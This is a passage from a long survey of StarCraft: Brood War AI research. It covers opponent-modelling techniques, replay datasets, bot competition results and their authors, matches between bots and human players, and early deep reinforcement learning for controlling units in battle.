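The model therefore inferred what the opponent already had well, even from a few sightings, but it could hardly predict the next building when most were hidden. The replays came from highly skilled players, whose timings are fairly regular, so the model would be less accurate against an opponent with unusual timings.

*A Bayesian Model for Opening Prediction in RTS Games*, also by Synnaeve and Bessière, presented a related model that predicted named openings. They used a clustering algorithm to help label the replays.

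Synnaeve and Bessière also used Bayesian models to move units, though they set most of these probabilities by hand instead of learning them from replays. In *A Bayesian Model for RTS Units Control applied to StarCraft*, each unit chooses among 24 directions and standing still. For each direction, the unit multiplies several probabilities, which depend on where its goal lies, how much damage it might take there, and whether other units, buildings or cliffs are in the way. This resembles the potential fields of the Blekinge bot, except that the bot adds its values instead of multiplying them.

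In battles between two groups of 12 Dragoons, units that always moved in the most probable direction beat StarCraft's built-in control 93% of the time, but they often crowded into the same good positions and collided. In a second version, each unit chose its direction at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which spread the units out. This version beat the first in 76% of battles with 12 Dragoons a side and in nearly all battles with 36.

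### Strategies without names

Weber and Mateas took their labels from players' vocabulary. Dereszynski, Hostetler and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Probabilistic Behavior Models in Real-Time Strategy Games*, wanted to find strategies without defining them in advance. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a player is always in one of a limited number of states that nobody can observe directly. The player moves to another state or stays at fixed intervals, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state also has its own probability of producing each type of unit. The training algorithm looks for the probabilities that best explain the recorded games, and a strategy is then a common path through the states.

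During a game, a player cannot see when the opponent produces each unit. *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues, 2012) therefore extended the model to keep a running total of each type of unit, adding production and subtracting losses. The new version also estimated how likely a scout was to see those units, based on how much of the opponent's main base and nearest expansion site the player had seen in the last 30 seconds. It allowed for units being clustered, since a scout that finds one Gateway will probably find the others.

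The group trained and tested the model on 509 games between Protoss and Terran, using only what the Terran player had seen. Players found an existing Robotics Facility with a probability of 0.37 and an existing Support Bay with a probability of 0.18, so not seeing a Support Bay was weak evidence that the opponent had none. Not seeing Dragoons was much stronger evidence that there were none, since Dragoons usually attack the scout.

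The baseline was the average number of each unit at the same time in other games. Once scouting began, the model estimated Dragoons and Zealots better than the baseline. It did worse for Probes, which nearly all experts produce on the same schedule, and, for a while, for Gateways. This is partly because a hidden Markov model does not track how much time has passed, so it can predict a Dragoon before anyone could have built one.

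One game shows how a bot might use the model. The Protoss player planned to fly a Reaver behind the Terran's defences to kill workers. After about three minutes, the Terran scouted a Robotics Facility. The model rated an Observatory as the most likely next step, but gave some probability to a Support Bay, which Reavers require. About two minutes later, the Terran found the Support Bay, and the predicted probability of a Reaver rose considerably, half a minute before the Protoss player built one. Hostetler and colleagues chose this game partly because the Terran scouted unusually well.

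### Tracking units out of sight, and EISBot

A bot also has to guess where the enemy's army has gone since it last saw it. Weber, Mateas and Jhala (2011), in *A Particle Model for State Estimation in Real-Time Strategy Games*, represented each enemy unit that had disappeared from view by a particle, a point with an estimated position, a course and a weight. The weight expresses how much the bot should still trust the estimate. In each cycle of the game, the program does the following:

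1. It moves every particle along its course, which combines the unit's last observed direction with the direction of a nearby narrow passage.
2. It lowers the weights.
3. It deletes particles whose weight has run out, and those in places the bot can now see.
4. It adds a particle with a weight of 1 for each unit that has just left the bot's view.

The researchers tuned the particles' speeds and decay rates on replays. They divided each map into regions, added up the visible units and the particle weights in each, and compared the total with the actual number of enemy units there. An optimization algorithm then adjusted the settings to reduce the difference. In the settings for Protoss against Zerg, particles for ground soldiers lasted 22 seconds and those for flyers lasted 6, while those for buildings and workers never expired.

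The tuned model scored 0.74 on a scale where 0 means forgetting every unit that leaves view and 1 means tracking all of them perfectly. A baseline that assumed every unit stayed where the bot last saw it scored 0.67, so most of the benefit came from remembering the units at all.

Weber's group used the particle model in EISBot, a Protoss bot that combined several such techniques. They wrote it in ABL, a reactive planning language in which the programmer writes many small behaviours, each with conditions for when it applies. The bot repeatedly chooses among the behaviours whose conditions hold. Separate managers handle different parts of the game. The particle model puts its estimates into a shared working memory, where they can trigger a behaviour that sends soldiers to defend a base or picks a target to attack. In 2009, Weber and Mateas had suggested connecting strategy predictions to a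 planner in the same way.

To test the particle model, the group ran EISBot against the built-in player of each race and three competition bots, including Overmind. Each version played 36 games:

| Information about units out of sight | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Last known positions | 67% |
| Tuned particle model | 78% |
| The whole map, without fog | 67% |

The tuned model won about four games more than each of the others, which could easily be luck. The last row is more surprising, because full knowledge of the map did not help. Weber and colleagues suggest that this is because the version with full knowledge had no need to scout, while in the other versions the scout happened to distract the enemy, for instance by drawing away a rush.

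### Larger replay collections

Weber and Mateas had recorded only the times of the players' first units and buildings. Researchers had to run the replays through StarCraft itself to recover the rest. Synnaeve and Bessière did this with BWAPI for 7,649 games for *A Dataset for StarCraft AI & an Example of Armies Clustering* (2012), and also recorded about 178,000 attacks. They used the data to study how much an army's mix of units matters. When the two armies had nearly the same value, the mix alone predicted the winner 63.2% of the time, slightly more often than value did (61.7%).

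Lin, Gehring and colleagues released a much larger collection, *STARDATA* (2017). Without using labels, they grouped Protoss players by how many units of each type they had during the first eight minutes. The groups reflected familiar openings, such as many Dragoons followed by Reavers. In *RedDwarfData* (2017), Merelo-Guervós, Fernández-Ares and colleagues published a small collection for teaching and quick experiments, with a few measurements that fit into an ordinary table.

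| Collection | Games | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Mateas | 5,493 | When each player first made each type of unit, building and upgrade |
| Synnaeve and Bessière | 7,649 | All orders, what each player saw, attacks, resources about once a second, and unit positions about every four seconds |
| *RedDwarfData* | 4,655 | Resources, the value of each side's units, and the winner |
| *STARDATA* | 65,646 | The full state of the game eight times a second, with up to 30 properties per unit |

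The figures for *STARDATA* come from Merelo-Guervós and colleagues, who add that it takes up 365 gigabytes even when compressed. Facebook's StarCraft defogger project later used neural networks to estimate what the fog hides. MSC, another 2017 collection, covers macromanagement in StarCraft II. Blizzard also released StarCraft II replays, and AlphaStar trained on 971,000 replays of the same game.

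Some published totals are confusing because they count players instead of games. Synnaeve and Bessière's build-tree model used "8806 replays". Weber and Mateas's 5,493 games give exactly that total if each game between two different races is counted twice, once for each player.

### A neural network that chooses what to build

A program that predicts an expert's next action can also be used to choose actions in a game. In *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning*, Justesen and Risi (2017) trained a neural network to predict what a Protoss player would produce next against a Terran opponent, then used the network to control production in UAlbertaBot.

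Justesen and Risi took their data from a database that Robertson and Watson had built from Synnaeve and Bessière's replays. The 2,005 games they used contained 789,571 decisions, about 394 per game. They described the situation at each decision with 210 numbers, covering what the player had, what was under construction and how far along it was, which enemy units and buildings the player had seen, and how much supply was left. The network passed these numbers through four layers of 128 artificial neurons each and gave a probability for each of the 58 things that a Protoss player can produce. Justesen and Risi trained it on 80% of the decisions and tested it on the rest, keeping each game's decisions together so that the network was never tested on a game it had partly seen in training.

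The network's first guess was wrong 54.6% of the time. The right answer was among its top three guesses in 77% of cases and among its top ten in 96%. Always guessing a Probe, the most common choice, would have been wrong 73.9% of the time. Without information about the enemy, the network's error rose to 58.2%. Experts therefore adapt to what they see of the enemy, but most of what is predictable about their production depends on their own position. No network could reach zero error, because two experts in the same situation may choose differently.

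The researchers tried two ways of turning the probabilities into decisions. The greedy version always produced the most likely item, while the sampling version drew an item at random according to the probabilities. Each played 100 games against StarCraft's built-in Terran player on one map:

| Production in UAlbertaBot | Games won |
|---|---|
| Network, sampling | 68% |
| Network, sampling, without information about the enemy | 59% |
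| Network, greedy | 53% |
| Random choice | 0% |
| Hand-written Dragoon rush | 100% |

The greedy version built an average of 33 Dragoons and 1.5 Zealots per game and researched no upgrades, because an upgrade is never the single most likely choice. Sampling produced an average of 17 Dragoons and 15 Zealots, much closer to the mixed army that experts prefer. The gap between the two sampling versions is in the expected direction, but with 100 games each it could be chance. The sampling network also won 45% of 100 games against UAlbertaBot's own Terran version, which played a fixed Marine rush.

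### Why good predictions did not win games

The network had learned a plan that made sense for an expert player, but UAlbertaBot could not carry it out. Like strong human players, the network chose new bases and a large army over an early attack, which made the games longer. UAlbertaBot made more mistakes when it had to control several bases and groups of units, and it sometimes failed to find room for more buildings. It also handled several advanced units so badly that Justesen and Risi had removed them from the network's options. The Dragoon rush usually avoided these problems by ending the game early.

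Imitation has another weakness. The network learned only from positions that skilled players had reached, but a bot's own mistakes can lead it into positions that rarely occur in their games. In a few late games, the greedy version ordered about 20 Pylons in a row. Its training did not penalise this, because it rewarded agreement with the human player regardless of who won.

Bots that only predicted the opponent's plans still had to choose a good response and carry it out in time. EISBot's games without fog suggest that better information is of little use to a bot that cannot act on it. Average accuracy can also be misleading, because a wrong guess about one more Probe hardly matters, while failing to foresee invisible Dark Templars can lose the game if the player has nothing that detects them.

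Researchers rarely measured whether a predictor improved a bot's play. Weber and Mateas tested their classifiers only on recorded games. *Multi-scale Bayesian modeling for RTS games*, by Synnaeve and Bessière, describes how to connect their models of strategy, tactics and unit control but evaluates each model separately. As late as 2017, Justesen and Risi wrote that nobody had shown the existing strategy predictors to be useful in a StarCraft bot.

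Bot programmers also had little reason to build a general predictor for the competitions. Most bots had only a few fixed strategies, some of which no professional would use, so the habits of human experts might not predict what a bot would do. And a bot that saved its results could learn by trial which of its openings beat a particular opponent, without recognising what that opponent was doing.

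## Which bots won, who wrote them, and how they fared against people

Even the winning bots mostly relied on a few scripted openings. This table lists the top three in order, except for SSCAIT's mixed division, where it lists only the winner. SSCAIT editions appear under the year they began, and some SSCAIT bots appear under their authors' names, as they did in the competition's own listings.

| Year | AIIDE | CIG | SSCAIT, student division | SSCAIT, mixed division |
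|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Overmind, Krasi0, Chronos | No result | – | – |
| 2011 | Skynet, UAlbertaBot, Aiur | Skynet, UAlbertaBot, Xelnaga | Roman Danielis (winner) | – |
| 2012 | Skynet, Aiur, UAlbertaBot | Skynet, UAlbertaBot, Aiur | DementorBot, Marcin Bartnicki, UAlbertaBot | IceBot |
| 2013 | UAlbertaBot, Skynet, Aiur | Skynet, UAlbertaBot, Aiur | Ximp, WOPR, UAlbertaBot | Krasi0 |
| 2014 | IceBot, Ximp, LetaBot | IceBot, Ximp, LetaBot | LetaBot, WOPR, UAlbertaBot | LetaBot |
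| 2015 | tscmoo, ZZZKBot, Overkill | ZZZKBot, tscmoo, Overkill | LetaBot, Carsten Nielsen, UAlbertaBot | KillerBot |
| 2016 | Iron, ZZZKBot, tscmoo | tscmoo, Iron, LetaBot | LetaBot, Wulibot, Zia Bot | LetaBot |
| 2017 | ZZZKBot, PurpleWave, Iron | ZZZKBot, tscmoo, PurpleWave | Wulibot, LetaBot, Carsten Nielsen | CherryPi |

Most of these results come from Čertický and colleagues. They list Xelnaga, a bot from Sejong University, in third place at CIG in 2012, but the organisers' announcement, TU Dortmund's *Skynet again* (2012), lists Aiur third.

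### Three Protoss bots, 2011 to 2013

Skynet, UAlbertaBot and Aiur filled the top three places at AIIDE for three years in a row, in a different order each time. All three played Protoss. According to Farooq and colleagues, Protoss's strong units let a bot do well with simple strategies.

Andrew Smith, a software engineer from the United Kingdom, wrote Skynet. According to Churchill, it had a solid economy and a good early defence, and later built an army of Zealots, Dragoons and Reavers. It was so good at kiting that a single Dragoon could kill several Zealots.

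Churchill and Sterling Oersten, a master's student, rewrote UAlbertaBot in 2011 and switched it from Zerg to Protoss. A Zerg player has to arrange buildings into a kind of maze to slow early attackers, a problem the group had hardly studied, and their build-order planner worked only for Protoss. The new bot rushed with Zealots and won many games within a few minutes. If the rush failed, it switched to Dragoons.

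Florian Richoux, a graduate student at the University of Nantes, wrote Aiur (Artificial Intelligence Using Randomness). At the start of each game, the bot picked one of five "moods", ranging from an immediate rush to an early second base. The mood influenced its build order, tactics and the timing of its first attack, according to *StarCraft Bots and Competitions* by Churchill, Preuss and colleagues.

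At AIIDE in 2011, when bots could not yet learn between games, Skynet, UAlbertaBot and Aiur formed a cycle. In 30 games per pairing, Skynet beat UAlbertaBot 26 times, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur 29 times, and Aiur beat Skynet 19 times. Skynet could stop UAlbertaBot's Zealots by kiting them. The first two results are very unlikely to be luck, but Aiur's 19 wins are weaker evidence, because if it and Skynet had been equally strong, Aiur would still have won at least 19 games about one time in ten. Skynet came first overall because it lost only about 17 of its 300 games against the other ten bots.

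In 2012 Richoux added a sixth mood, "cheese", in which Aiur rushes the opponent with Photon Cannons (Protoss defensive towers). Aiur had also become better at stopping early attacks, and it finished second behind Skynet.

UAlbertaBot won AIIDE in 2013 with 84.5% of its games, while Skynet won 72.8%. The SparCraft simulator now handled all the game's damage and armour types, so UAlbertaBot judged early battles better. Churchill's group had also fixed a bug that lost some games by making every worker chase an enemy scout. The bot rushed with Zealots against every opponent except Skynet. It used Dark Templars against Skynet because Skynet had handled them badly the year before. Only eight bots competed, so a strategy for one opponent affected a seventh of UAlbertaBot's games.

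A few weeks earlier at CIG, where bots could not learn, Skynet had won 91.1% of its games and an older version of UAlbertaBot 67.4%. Churchill and colleagues report that this competition had 32 rounds, so with eight bots the correct total is probably 896 games.

### Terran and Zerg bots, 2014 to 2018

By 2014, bot authors had learned to prepare for early Protoss attacks. IceBot, a Terran bot by Nguyen Duc Tung and others, usually began with bunkers and attacked once certain conditions were met. It had finished fifth of eight at AIIDE in 2013, and a larger team had since reworked its strategies.

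Tomas Vajda, a student from Čertický's course, wrote Ximp, which protected an early second base with Photon Cannons. It stayed on the defensive until it had enough Carriers, then attacked across the map with them. In 2013 it crashed in every game on one of the ten maps and came fourth, winning 56.6% of its games. It must have won about 63% on the other nine, which would have been enough for third place. Vajda fixed the crashes, and in 2014 Ximp won 84.6% of its games, just behind IceBot's 85.9%. LetaBot, by Martin Rooijackers of Maastricht University, came third. One of its strategies was a bunker rush, in which Terran workers built bunkers near the enemy's base for Marines to shoot from.

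No Zerg bot had entered CIG from 2012 to 2014, but Zerg bots took the first three places at both AIIDE and CIG in 2015. ZZZKBot, by the software engineer Chris Coxe, won CIG with the four-pool rush, the fastest attack in StarCraft. The bot makes no extra workers at first and builds a Spawning Pool as soon as it has 200 minerals. The mining rate from Churchill and Buro's planner gives a rough timetable:

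1. The game starts with 50 minerals, and four Drones gather the other 150 in about 833 frames.
2. One Drone turns into the Spawning Pool, which takes 1,200 frames. Meanwhile, the other three gather about 160 minerals, enough for six Zerglings.
3. The Zerglings hatch 420 frames later, around frame 2,450, or after 1 minute and 42 seconds.

A Protoss player who makes no Probes beyond the starting four has a first Zealot at about frame 2,700. Most players make more Probes first, so theirs comes later. The Zerglings still have to cross the map, so an opponent who recognises the rush has some time to respond, but most bots did not respond. ZZZKBot won 81.0% of its games at CIG and 87.8% at AIIDE.

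Vegard Mella's tscmoo finished ahead of it at AIIDE, winning 88.5% of its games. Tscmoo had nearly a dozen strategies, mostly for the middle and late game, and learned which ones worked against each opponent. Overkill, by Sijia Xu, a data engineer from China, relied mainly on Mutalisks, as Overmind had.

Iron, the AIIDE winner of 2016, was unusual in that each unit chose its own behaviour from a set of 25. All units had the same aim of reaching and destroying the enemy's main base. Other parts of the program recommended what to build and train.

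In 2017 ZZZKBot won both AIIDE and CIG. By then it could also open with faster Zerglings, Mutalisks or Hydralisks (Zerg ground units that shoot). If its first attack did not end the game, it researched upgrades and switched to stronger flyers. The Protoss bot PurpleWave came second at AIIDE. Before a battle, it simulated tactics such as charging, retreating or fighting with workers against the enemy's possible tactics and compared the results.

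Samsung's SAIDA won AIIDE in 2018, ahead of Facebook's CherryPi. A group in China came third. According to MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*, the group built its bot in six weeks from existing code.

### Learning which opening to play

A bot with several openings has to decide how long to keep trying the ones that have done badly. An opening that lost its first two games may have been unlucky, but every further test may cost another game. From 2012 UAlbertaBot made this choice with UCB1, a formula that Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer had published in 2002. For each opening, the bot calculates

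score = w/n + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is how many games it has played with that opening against the current opponent, w is how many of these it won, and N is its total number of games against that opponent. It then plays the opening with the highest score. This is the same rule that the UCT search uses for moves, with K set to √2.

Suppose that a bot has won 8 of 10 games with a Zealot rush and 1 of 3 with a Dragoon opening, so N is 13. The scores are

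- Zealot rush: 8/10 + √(2 ln 13 / 10) ≈ 0.80 + 0.72 = 1.52
- Dragoon opening: 1/3 + √(2 ln 13 / 3) ≈ 0.33 + 1.31 = 1.64

The bot plays the Dragoon opening because three games are too few to judge that opening. If the bot loses, the opening's score drops to 1.40 and the bot goes back to the Zealot rush. If the bot wins, the score rises slightly to 1.65 and the bot plays the Dragoon opening again.

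These tests can noticeably lower a bot's win rate. Each pair of bots played 184 games at AIIDE in 2012. If the Zealot rush really won 80% of the time and the Dragoon opening a third of the time, a bot using UCB1 would play the Dragoon opening in roughly 20 of those games. It would win about nine fewer games than if it had always used the Zealot rush, a drop of about five percentage points.

UAlbertaBot entered the 2012 competition with new Dragoon and Dark Templar openings that the group had implemented poorly. Its win rate rose from 60% early in the competition to 68.6% at the end, as it learned to choose its Zealot rush instead. Churchill writes that the bot would have finished second rather than third if it had rushed with Zealots in every game. He turned learning off for CIG that year, and UAlbertaBot came second.

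Aiur used a simpler method. It first tried its moods equally often, then favoured those that had worked against the current opponent. Its win rate rose from 50% to 58.5% at AIIDE in 2013, and from 63% to 73% in 2015.

Because one bot's win is another's loss, the average win rate of all the bots is always 50%. A bot that does not learn will therefore win less often as its opponents improve. Iron lost its lead this way at AIIDE in 2017.

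These bots could only learn which of their existing openings to use, and they needed many games against the same opponent to do so. Tournaments between programs provided those games.

### Who wrote the bots

Early on, most AIIDE entrants came from universities. Buro and Churchill count 13 academic and 5 independent teams in 2011, although only 13 bots appear in the final results. By 2018, most authors had no affiliation. Individuals working alone had done well from the start. Smith won with Skynet in 2011 and 2012, and in 2015 Mella, Coxe and Xu, all from outside the universities, took the top three places.

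Bot programmers had little to gain financially. In the first two years, the programmers of the three best AIIDE bots received collector's editions of StarCraft II. The SSCAIT organisers crowdfunded some prize money for students in 2012 and 2013.

University teams ranged from single students to a whole class at Berkeley. Some academic authors also used their bots for research, as Churchill did with UAlbertaBot. According to TU Dortmund's *10 Bots* (2011), Ho-Chul Cho and Kyung-Joong Kim of Sejong University wrote Xelnaga. Kim later ran the CIG competition.

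### Bots built from other bots

Besides LetaBot, the bots that started from UAlbertaBot included Overkill and Steamhammer, a Zerg bot by the programmer Jay Scott. KillAll in turn started from Overkill, and a team of 13 people in China combined parts of UAlbertaBot and Steamhammer in a bot called cpac.

Churchill had made UAlbertaBot's code easy to reuse. From 2015, a text file listed the bot's openings and many of its tactical settings, so authors could change them without recompiling. In *StarCraft bots*, Scott recommends UAlbertaBot as a starting point because of its clean design, build-order planner and combat simulator. He advises most people against starting from tscmoo, a stronger bot with more complicated and idiosyncratic code. In 2017 Churchill turned UAlbertaBot into CommandCenter, the first bot that could play both Brood War and StarCraft II.

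The IceBot team started with Aiur's design and changed it to play Terran. Two of the top three bots of 2014, IceBot and LetaBot, were developed from Protoss bots that had led the competition in earlier years. Overkill started from UAlbertaBot's code and finished half a percentage point ahead of UAlbertaBot in 2015.

Xelnaga was a version of Aiur modified to attack early with Dark Templars. At CIG 2012, it won about 70% of its games against Skynet on maps with three starting positions, probably because its Dark Templars killed Skynet's workers. But it consistently lost to Aiur and finished well behind it.

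Čertický and colleagues list the techniques of 15 bots that were active in 2017:

| Technique | Bots that used it |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 15 |
| Simulation | 11 |
| Saved files for learning during competitions | 9 |
| Heuristic search | 8 |
| Machine learning | 5 |

The number of bots that used machine learning is uncertain. The table lists cpac as not using it, but the accompanying text describes a neural network that chose cpac's units, which its team had trained on a large collection of games. Counting cpac would bring the total to six. The table also counts ZZZKBot, whose rules choose an opening based on past results, but leaves out MegaBot, which also learned from past results. Krasi0's code was not public, so its entry is based on what its author said.

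Čertický and colleagues chose bots with relatively complex techniques, so the 15 are not a typical sample. Using more techniques did not guarantee better results. Iron is listed as using only rules, yet it came third at AIIDE in 2017. ZZZKBot, listed as using neither search nor simulation, came first.

The list also includes StarcraftGP, a program that wrote other StarCraft bots. It produced C++ code using genetic programming, which repeatedly varies programs and keeps the most successful ones. Its first two bots, Salsa and Tequila, were the first bots not written directly by a person to compete in an international competition.

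### The 2010 matches and the press

In the 2010 exhibition, the human player =DoGo=, who had competed at the World Cyber Games in 2001, beat the top bots. Kotaku's *You Can’t Beat This Starcraft AI* (2010) reported his win but still called the university bots "almost invincible".

PC Gamer's *University developed StarCraft AI defeats pro players* based its headline on a game in which Overmind beat Oriol Vinyals, the team's coach. Engadget's *Berkeley Overmind AI wins the 2010 StarCraft AI competition* described Vinyals as a former top player in Spain and said that Overmind beat him only after several attempts. Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Tale Of The Ultimate Starcraft AI* was more careful, mentioning one former professional and adding that the bot was far from beating the best current players.

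Ben Weber, who organised the competition, tested Kotaku's claim by playing the winners of all four tournaments, as he describes in Expressive Intelligence Studio's *Man vs Bot*. He was a keen player but far below professional level. FreSCBot beat him in small battles on flat ground, but he won all three battles against it on more complex terrain, which he could use to his advantage. He beat MimicBot 2–1 in the restricted game.

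In the complete game, he beat Overmind 3–0, once with each race. Overmind's Mutalisks gave him trouble in the first game, but it lost to an early Zealot rush in the second and a fast Zergling rush in the third. The Berkeley team later admitted that rushes easily beat their bot.

Weber's own bot, EISBot, had done moderately well against people online. Expressive Intelligence Studio's *EISBot Shows Potential Versus Human Players* (2010) reports that an early version won over 30% of 40 matches with a single Dragoon rush. Weber, Mateas and Jhala later reported that EISBot ranked above 48% of the human players on a competitive server, which was still well below professional level.

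### Matches from 2011 to 2018

After the 2011 AIIDE competition, Vinyals played against the winning bot, Skynet, and beat it easily. He thought it had "good macro, generally good micro, but bad strategic decisions". Skynet attacked a base defended by siege tanks, although the attack had no chance of success. In the last battle, its units shot at Vinyals's Medics while his tanks broke through.

AIIDE held similar matches in later years. In 2015, an expert called Djem5 played seven games against the top three bots. Scott writes that the bots looked helpless in every game. In-Suk Oh, a former StarCraft II professional who helped to run CIG, played most of that year's CIG bots. He easily stopped ZZZKBot's rush, and the bot could not recover. He also scouted the buildings that revealed tscmoo's plan to make flyers. The bot kept to that plan, so he prepared a counter and won.

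All these matches had very few players. In *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test with 45 people, split equally among novices, medium players and experts. Each person played one game against each of six bots. The study used 18 bots in all, the top three from each AIIDE competition from 2011 to 2015 and the next three from 2015.

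People won 237 of the 270 games. The bots beat novices in 25 of 90 games, medium players in 7 of 90 and experts in 1 of 90. The rules slightly favoured the bots, since nobody could play a second game against a bot using what they had learned from the first.

Kim and colleagues also asked the players to rate the bots, and ran a new tournament between 15 of them. The 2015 bots dominated the tournament, but the players did not rate them higher than older bots. The players gave high ratings to Skynet, which did poorly against the newer bots. Across all the bots, the correlation between the players' ratings of overall performance and the bots' win rates against each other was only 0.05.

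Kim and colleagues conclude that bots had hardly improved from a human player's point of view, though the game results are a little more favourable. The 2015 bots played a third of the games against people and had about 15 of the bots' 33 wins. They won about 17% of their games, compared with 10% for the older bots, but a difference of this size could be chance.

At the end of October 2017, Sejong University organised a match between three bots and three people. Two of the bots were ZZZKBot and tscmoo, and the third was MJBot, which the university had designed to play against people. According to Čertický and colleagues, the nine games went as follows:

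| Player | Against ZZZKBot | Against tscmoo | Against MJBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, rated around 1100 | Lost | Lost | Won |
| Middle-level player, rated around 1500 | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Byung-Gu Song, professional | Won | Won | Won |

The novice's only win came from a programming error that stopped MJBot from finishing the game. Overall, the bots won five of nine games, but none against the professional. The BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* gives Song's score as 4–0 because it includes another game against a bot from Facebook. His games took 27 minutes in total. The Norwegian bot made 19,000 actions a minute, while top players make up to 600. Song found some of the bots' reactions "stunning", but thought the bots played too cautiously.

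Kim and Lee (2017), in *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft—for Now*, called this the "world's first contest" between AI systems and professionals. That is doubtful, because the CIG organisers had held a demonstration game against the professional JiHoon Seo in 2011.

After the 2018 AIIDE competition, Churchill told MIT Technology Review that bots could beat some amateurs but "aren't even close" to the best professionals.

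### How people beat the bots

In 2012, the expert player Bakuryu played a demonstration game against the bot Aiur. About five minutes in, he noticed that Aiur's Zealots would chase a single Zergling. He used the Zergling to keep them busy while he made more Drones and built a larger economy. Čertický and colleagues describe what may be the same game, in which a player led a bot's army all over the map with one Zergling until his own army was ready.

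A combat simulation can cause this kind of mistake. It correctly predicts that an army will beat one Zergling, so the bot keeps attacking. But the Zergling is faster, so the army never catches it, and the simulation does not account for what the opponent is building in the meantime. A person notices this after a few seconds and turns back.

Scott describes a related problem with siege tanks. Some bots ran into the tanks' fire, retreated because they could not win, lost sight of the tanks, and ran back into range. A bot could avoid this by remembering where the tanks were and assuming they were probably still there.

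In the test by Kim and colleagues, players most often complained about the bots' decisions. Expert players reported that bots:

- continued with their original plan after scouting, and built units that were poorly suited to the enemy's army
- ignored the terrain and fought where it favoured the opponent
- avoided small losses even when holding an important position was worth more than the units.

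The players rated the bots higher for controlling units in battle and for their opening build orders. Experts watching replays also thought bots had improved over the years, with better armies and plans for the middle and late game. But most bots still chose a plan at the start of a game and rarely changed it much.

Scott writes that bots could beat an average player, but usually only once, because the player had worked out how to win by the next game. At SSCAIT in 2015, an average player lost badly to a bot and then won the second game.

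## Company laboratories and deep learning in Brood War, 2016 to 2018

In 2016 researchers at Facebook began using reinforcement learning to train neural networks to fight battles in Brood War. This method, deep reinforcement learning, had recently produced programs that learned to play most of the classic Atari video games at a human level from only the screen and the score. A StarCraft player commands an army rather than one character with a few buttons, as in the Atari games, so the Facebook group started with small battles. Groups at Alibaba, University College London and Oxford soon did the same.

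### Connecting the game to a neural network

Bot authors usually wrote C++ programs for BWAPI, while the Facebook researchers built their networks in Torch, a machine-learning toolkit. Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues (2016), in *TorchCraft*, presented a library that connects the two. TorchCraft places a small server inside the running game, which repeats three steps:

1. The server sends the learning program a description of the game, including each unit's type, position, health, current target and the time until it can fire again.
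2. The learning program feeds these numbers into its network and turns the output into commands.
3. The server passes the commands to the game, which then continues.

The game waits for the network, so a slow network does not miss its turn during training. Researchers can also run several copies of the game at once to gather experience faster. Synnaeve and colleagues sent a structured description of the game as well as images to make it easier to try many kinds of model.

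### Trying out a whole plan at a time

In *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (2016), Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues used this connection to train networks in four kinds of battle. The reward was the damage the network's units dealt minus the damage they took, adjusted for the number of units still alive.

In a battle of 15 Marines against 16, each Marine can move in eight directions or attack any of 16 enemies, which gives 24¹⁵, or about 5 × 10²⁰, combinations of commands. The network chooses a command for one Marine at a time, taking into account those already chosen, so it needs to score only 15 × 24 = 360 commands.

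A learning program also has to try new things. The standard methods, Q-learning and REINFORCE, do this by sometimes giving a random command. In a battle, random commands scatter the army, and it dies before the program learns anything useful. To find out whether concentrating fire works, the program has to make the whole group do it for several seconds.

Usunier and colleagues therefore changed the network slightly before each battle and kept the change until the battle ended. The last layer of the network has a list of weights, w, which determine how much each feature of a command counts towards its score. Training works roughly as follows:

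1. Choose a random direction u and change the weights to w + δu, where δ is a small number.
2. Fight the whole battle with these weights, always giving each unit its highest-scoring command.
3. Add up the reward, R, and shift w in proportion to R × u. This moves the weights towards the change if the battle went well, and away from it if the battle went badly.
4. Adjust the earlier layers using a rough estimate of how they affected the result.
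5. Choose a new direction for the next battle.

Over many battles, the shifts in step 3 average out to the direction in which the reward rises fastest.

The opponent was always StarCraft's built-in computer player, whose units walked towards the network's. This table gives the share of 1,000 test battles that each method won. In the "no commands" column, the built-in player controlled both sides:

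| Battle | No commands | Best script | Q-learning | REINFORCE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots on each side | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 5 Marines on each side | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 15 Marines against 16 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 15 Wraiths against 17 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

The new method clearly beat the standard ones in the larger battles, but with 15 Marines it did no better than leaving the Marines alone. The four scores match those of the neural network that Churchill, Lin and Synnaeve compared with portfolio greedy search in 2017, so the two networks are almost certainly the same.

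Usunier and colleagues estimate that a human expert would win all of these battles by concentrating fire and pulling damaged units back. Their network learned to concentrate fire, though it wasted some shots, and it did not learn to pull units back. It also adapted poorly to new army sizes. After training on 15 Marines against 16, it won only 17% of battles with 18 against 20, while Marines given no commands won 63%. The Wraith network did better, winning 76% of battles with 18 against 20.

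These battles were much simpler than those in a real game. The network received information about every unit, no unit used spells, and neither side had more than two types of unit. The network gave commands only every nine frames.

### Sharing credit among units

If five Marines win a battle in which four shoot the same enemy and the fifth runs around in a corner, giving all five the same reward encourages the running as much as the shooting. Over thousands of battles, it may become clear that shooting contributes more, but each additional unit makes this harder to detect because the others are also trying actions at random.

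Rewarding each Marine only for its own damage also gives no credit to a Marine that deals no damage but draws enemy fire away from its companions, even though that Marine may help the team most.

Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*, tried to solve this by letting units exchange information. The researchers worked at University College London and the Chinese company Alibaba. Their system, BiCNet, works as follows:

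1. Each unit receives a description of the battle and its own local view.
2. All units use copies of the same network, linked in a row. Signals travel along the row in both directions, so information about any unit can reach all the others before they act.
3. The network gives each unit three numbers: the probability that it should attack rather than move, and the direction and distance of the target.
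4. Each unit's reward depends on the health lost by the enemies and companions it is currently interacting with.
5. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward each unit will receive in the future. Training adjusts every unit's behaviour to increase the total for all units, so a unit can learn to help others at its own expense.

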